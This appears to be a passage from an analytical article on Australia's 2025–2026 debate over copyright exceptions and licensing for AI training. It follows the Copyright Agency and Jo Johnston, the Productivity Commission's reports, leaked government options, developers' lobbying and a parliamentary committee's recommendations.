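The agency objected to the idea the next day. Johnston accepted in a statement that AI could raise productivity, "but not by stripping value from the creative industries" (Copyright Agency, 2025). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, had already said that the government had no plans to change the law.

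In its full reply in September, the Copyright Agency cited two of the Commission's concessions in the interim report. One was that an exception was unlikely to affect whether Australians could use AI models, and the other was that it might not bring any extra training of large models to Australia. The agency also argued that letting owners opt out would not make an exception acceptable. Small owners struggle to use the available methods. Some developers reportedly ignore robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, and others find the same text on another site. OpenAI had also complained to the British government about unclear opt-out standards, although it wanted an exception with no opt-out.

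Another of the agency's arguments was weaker. The agency noted that Singapore has an exception, yet a company was building a data centre across the border in Malaysia, which has none. Cheaper land or electricity could explain that choice, and many data centres are never used to train a model.

### The October 2025 decision and the licensing review

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a copyright exception for AI training on 26 October 2025. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she described it as a proposal to let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". Johnston applauded the government on behalf of the Copyright Agency's members (Copyright Agency, 2025). She called creative works "an essential input into AI development" and said developers should adopt business models that reflected this.

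However, Rowland had not ruled out changing the Copyright Act. She also asked CAIRG, the government's consultative group, whether Australia should keep voluntary licensing or adopt "a new paid collective licensing framework". The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists Johnston, as Jo Johnston, among the 20 members of the steering committee, which helps the department test ideas and refine its questions.

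The department's consultation paper set out three options. Option A kept voluntary licensing. Option B was a statutory licence for AI, and Option C was extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society can license the works of owners who have never joined it.

The Copyright Agency supported Option A. It knew of no Australian developer whose licensing needs were unmet, and suggested that the government encourage licensing through its own purchasing, grant conditions and tax incentives. Screenrights (2025) instead supported Option C because it thought reform would improve smaller owners' access to licensing. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, preferred voluntary deals and argued that compulsory schemes are too static. It agreed with the agency on this, but the two disagreed about how freely developers should be able to train AI.

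The Productivity Commission's final report, published on 19 December, recommended waiting three years while the government monitored licensing markets, creative incomes and overseas court decisions, with a possible independent review afterwards. As Ashurst explains, the Commission found that direct deals were emerging for books, news and music, but that licensing the open web on a large scale was not commercially feasible in Australia. ARIA (2025), the recording industry's association, took the recommendation to wait as confirmation that the copyright system was "robust, fit for purpose", though the Commission's findings were more mixed.

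### Johnston's essay and the proposed fund

In her April 2026 essay for Books+Publishing, Johnston compared the previous year's campaign to standing at the Bastille "with pens instead of pitchforks". She wrote that the outcome felt "more like a pause than a conclusion" because the big AI companies were still lobbying, were establishing themselves in Sydney and Canberra, and were putting "serious money on the table".

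Johnston was right about the lobbying but less careful about the Commission. She said it had "reversed its earlier stance", although its interim report had only sought comments on an exception. She also said its three-year recommendation gave the sector "breathing space", but the government was free to act sooner.

In May, the Copyright Agency (2026) asked the government to use the next national cultural policy to repeat its rejection of weaker copyright laws. The same month, 18 media organisations, including News Corp, Nine and the ABC, issued a joint statement against any retreat from that position.

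By July 2026, AI companies were offering to pay into a fund for creators each year and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for a text and data mining exception. The journalist Jacqueline So (2026) reported the offer and Johnston's reply in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, drawing both from the *Australian Financial Review*. Johnston said the fund would remove "the economic framework for how creators are rewarded" and leave their rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse".

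This is her best public argument on the issue. An owner with a legal right can refuse an offer and ask for more, while a creator who depends on a fund can only apply for a share of whatever the companies and the government provide. But many authors earn nothing from AI training now, and even a modest fund would pay them something, so Johnston's objection is more convincing about the long term than about next year's income.

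The offer divided the governing Labor Party, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rowland maintained that the government would not change its position, while Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, was responsible for securing AI infrastructure investment.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to settle the matter in a speech on 15 July. He said no company should use Australian work to build or train AI without the artist's control, including "control of the price and value of their work", and that anything less was theft. He also pledged to strengthen copyright law, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). In an unsigned statement, the Copyright Agency (2026) said its members would welcome the commitment and that it was working on licences for various AI uses.

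Albanese's standard was stricter than the agency's own practice. Under a collective licence, members choose only whether to take part and do not individually control the price.

### The options leaked in September 2026

Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock presented confidential documents to the Senate. They contained screenshots of a government consultation called "AI on Australian Terms", according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The government had put forward two proposals:

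- A developer that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected.
- A developer would make deals with collecting societies and other organisations of owners, which could also license the work of non-members in the same industry.

Under both, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

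Critics soon described more options. The American publishers' association News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations wrote to Albanese in October about reports that developers might get legal protection by paying into a pool instead of reaching a set number of deals. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote in November that it understood the government was also considering a statutory licence. The table compares these options with the present law and gives the most likely arrangement where the government has not published details.

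| Option | Who could refuse | Who would pay | Who would set the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing (present law) | Every owner | The developer pays owners who agree | The parties; the Tribunal can settle disputes over collective licences |
| Exception with an opt-out | Owners who protect their work | Nobody | No price |
| Payment pool | Probably owners who protect their work | Developers pay into a fund | Undecided; probably the government, after negotiation |
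| Required number of deals | Owners who protect their work | The developer pays only the owners it makes deals with | The parties to each deal |
| Statutory licence | Nobody | The developer pays through a collecting society | The society and developers, or the Tribunal if they disagree |
| Extended collective licence | Owners who opt out, including non-members | The developer pays through a collecting society | The society and developers, probably with the Tribunal as a backstop |

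The required number of deals would be the harshest on small owners. If the law required 20 deals, a developer could sign up 20 large publishers and record companies, then train on an illustrator's website without paying the illustrator. The twenty-first publisher would also lose most of its bargaining power, because the developer would no longer need its permission. Under an extended collective licence, the illustrator would at least be entitled to a share of the fee if the collecting society could identify the images and find their owner.

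The opt-out would be difficult to use under either proposal. An author can ask a publisher to block automated visitors to its site, but has no control over pirated copies or long extracts on other sites. An opt-out also comes too late for models that developers have already trained.

Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes the first proposal for owners without a deal, because developers could use their work for free and without permission. It is a less accurate description of the second, which involves payment and resembles the licensing framework that Rowland had openly asked CAIRG to examine. But neither proposal meets the standard in Albanese's speech, because an artist who did nothing would lose control of both the use of their work and its price. Labor responded that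 it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

The government planned to propose a new law on AI licensing. The copyright scholar Rita Matulionyte asked what it would look like in an article of 24 September that the News/Media Alliance cited. The government had still not released a draft when the Digital Creators Coalition wrote its letter on 2 November.

### The agency and extended collective licensing

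Johnston has made no known public statement on the leaked options. The Copyright Agency's clearest position on extended collective licensing is still its CAIRG response of December 2025. The agency said the scheme would bring "limited benefits" for text and images because voluntary licences already existed, and that administration would cost too much for the value of the extra works.

The agency would be an obvious candidate to run such a scheme for text and images. It could then license many more works and take its usual deductions from a larger pool of fees. Its view has some credibility because it argued against the idea despite this potential gain.

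But its objection was practical, and it did not argue that licensing non-members' works without asking them would be wrong. In its September 2025 reply to the Productivity Commission, the Copyright Agency had described statutory licences as "a compulsory acquisition" of the owner's right to refuse. An extended licence takes away less, because owners can opt out, but the same concern applies to owners who never hear about it. The agency's own business licence also includes some members in new AI uses unless they opt out, but those members, unlike non-members, had authorised the agency to license their work to businesses.

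A practical objection can also weaken as circumstances change. If big developers were ready to pay, the extra works might be worth the cost of administration. The agency told the government that if the government ever decided to intervene, it would want a chance to make the scheme work well for owners and licensees. In 2025 the agency was comparing extended licensing with the existing law. If the alternative were a required number of deals, extended licensing would probably be better for most of its members.

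If the agency ran one, it would again collect money for people it had no contact with, and some of that money would go unclaimed. Its use of unclaimed fees for advocacy had caused the 2017 controversy.

### The case for changing the law

The developers' strongest argument rests on the Commission's finding about the open web. Building a general model requires text from hundreds of millions of websites, many without an identifiable owner. Even if a developer held ten thousand licences, any owner not covered by them could still sue over training in Australia. The orphan works scheme that Parliament passed in March 2026 offers developers little help. According to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*, it limits owners' later claims only if the user has first searched diligently for the owner, which is impractical for a billion web pages.

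Developers copy the same websites overseas. On this view, the present law only moves AI training to other countries, along with the investment and any payment Australia could require for it, without protecting Australian creators. The Business Council of Australia wants developers to have "legal certainty to use lawfully accessed materials", with copyright owners free to opt out or make their own deals.

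Anthropic made a similar case to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, as The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reported. It argued that copyright restrictions prevented it from training models in Australia, and asked for targeted exemptions similar to the opt-out model under consideration. It also argued that training advanced models locally would help Australia defend itself against hostile users of AI. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training until Australia dealt with the copyright barriers.

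Creative organisations replied that a licence would give the companies the certainty they wanted. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," said Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS. The ABC said it was a fallacy that individual deals were unfeasible, because it handled large numbers of copyright works and contracts on a much smaller budget than the companies had. The comparison is limited, because the ABC generally knows whose work it is using and developers scraping the web often do not.

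The creative sector has a better argument in the Commission's own findings. If licences for books, news and music are already emerging, the difficulty of licensing anonymous web pages does not justify an exception for novels and newspapers. The Queenslander mentions a new example, a deal in which the agency lets Commonwealth Bank's workplace AI tools use news articles, research papers and book extracts for a fee. Because the bank is using AI tools rather than training a large model, the deal does not show that an AI developer would pay.

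Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal in September 2026, for part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland, although copyright law had not changed. It was expected to run its models there but not to train them unless the law changed. Some of the promised investment will therefore come even if the law stays the same, and the government is deciding how much it would give up for the rest.

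### The parliamentary committee

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on 20 August 2026. The Copyright Agency's advocacy page lists a September submission to the committee on AI and copyright, and two submissions to other bodies, in September and October, on data centres and AI infrastructure. The agency urged the government not to weaken copyright settings. Johnston herself is not known to have given evidence to the committee.

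In October the committee's chair and deputy chair sent Albanese a letter with early advice. According to Bledsoe's *WTF now?! #56* (2026), they called for a review of copyright that would address barriers to AI training in Australia while keeping creators paid and in control. This partly favoured the developers' position, since the agency denied that copyright was a barrier. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter. If it had, the letter would be a less useful guide to the committee's independent view.

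In November, the music industry body APRA launched a public campaign called "Not theirs to take", with support from the Australian Society of Authors, ARIA and *The Guardian*, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). The campaign asked people to sign a petition, write to their local member and answer a poll about creators' control of their work. Because the poll was put to the campaign's own visitors, it can show how strongly supporters feel but not what Australians in general think.

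The committee published its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee argued that creators should be paid when their work trains AI models, and recommended a mechanism to make this easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that did not comply. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS welcomed a finding that creators must keep control of their work. A free exception would not fit these principles, and a statutory licence would be hard to reconcile with creators' control. An extended collective licence might fit if the government regards an opt-out as control.

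None of the recommendations had become law by 24 November, and no bill on AI licensing was public by early December. Developers still generally needed permission to train on protected works in Australia. Johnston spoke for the agency as chief executive in July, and there was no public sign by early December that she had left the post.
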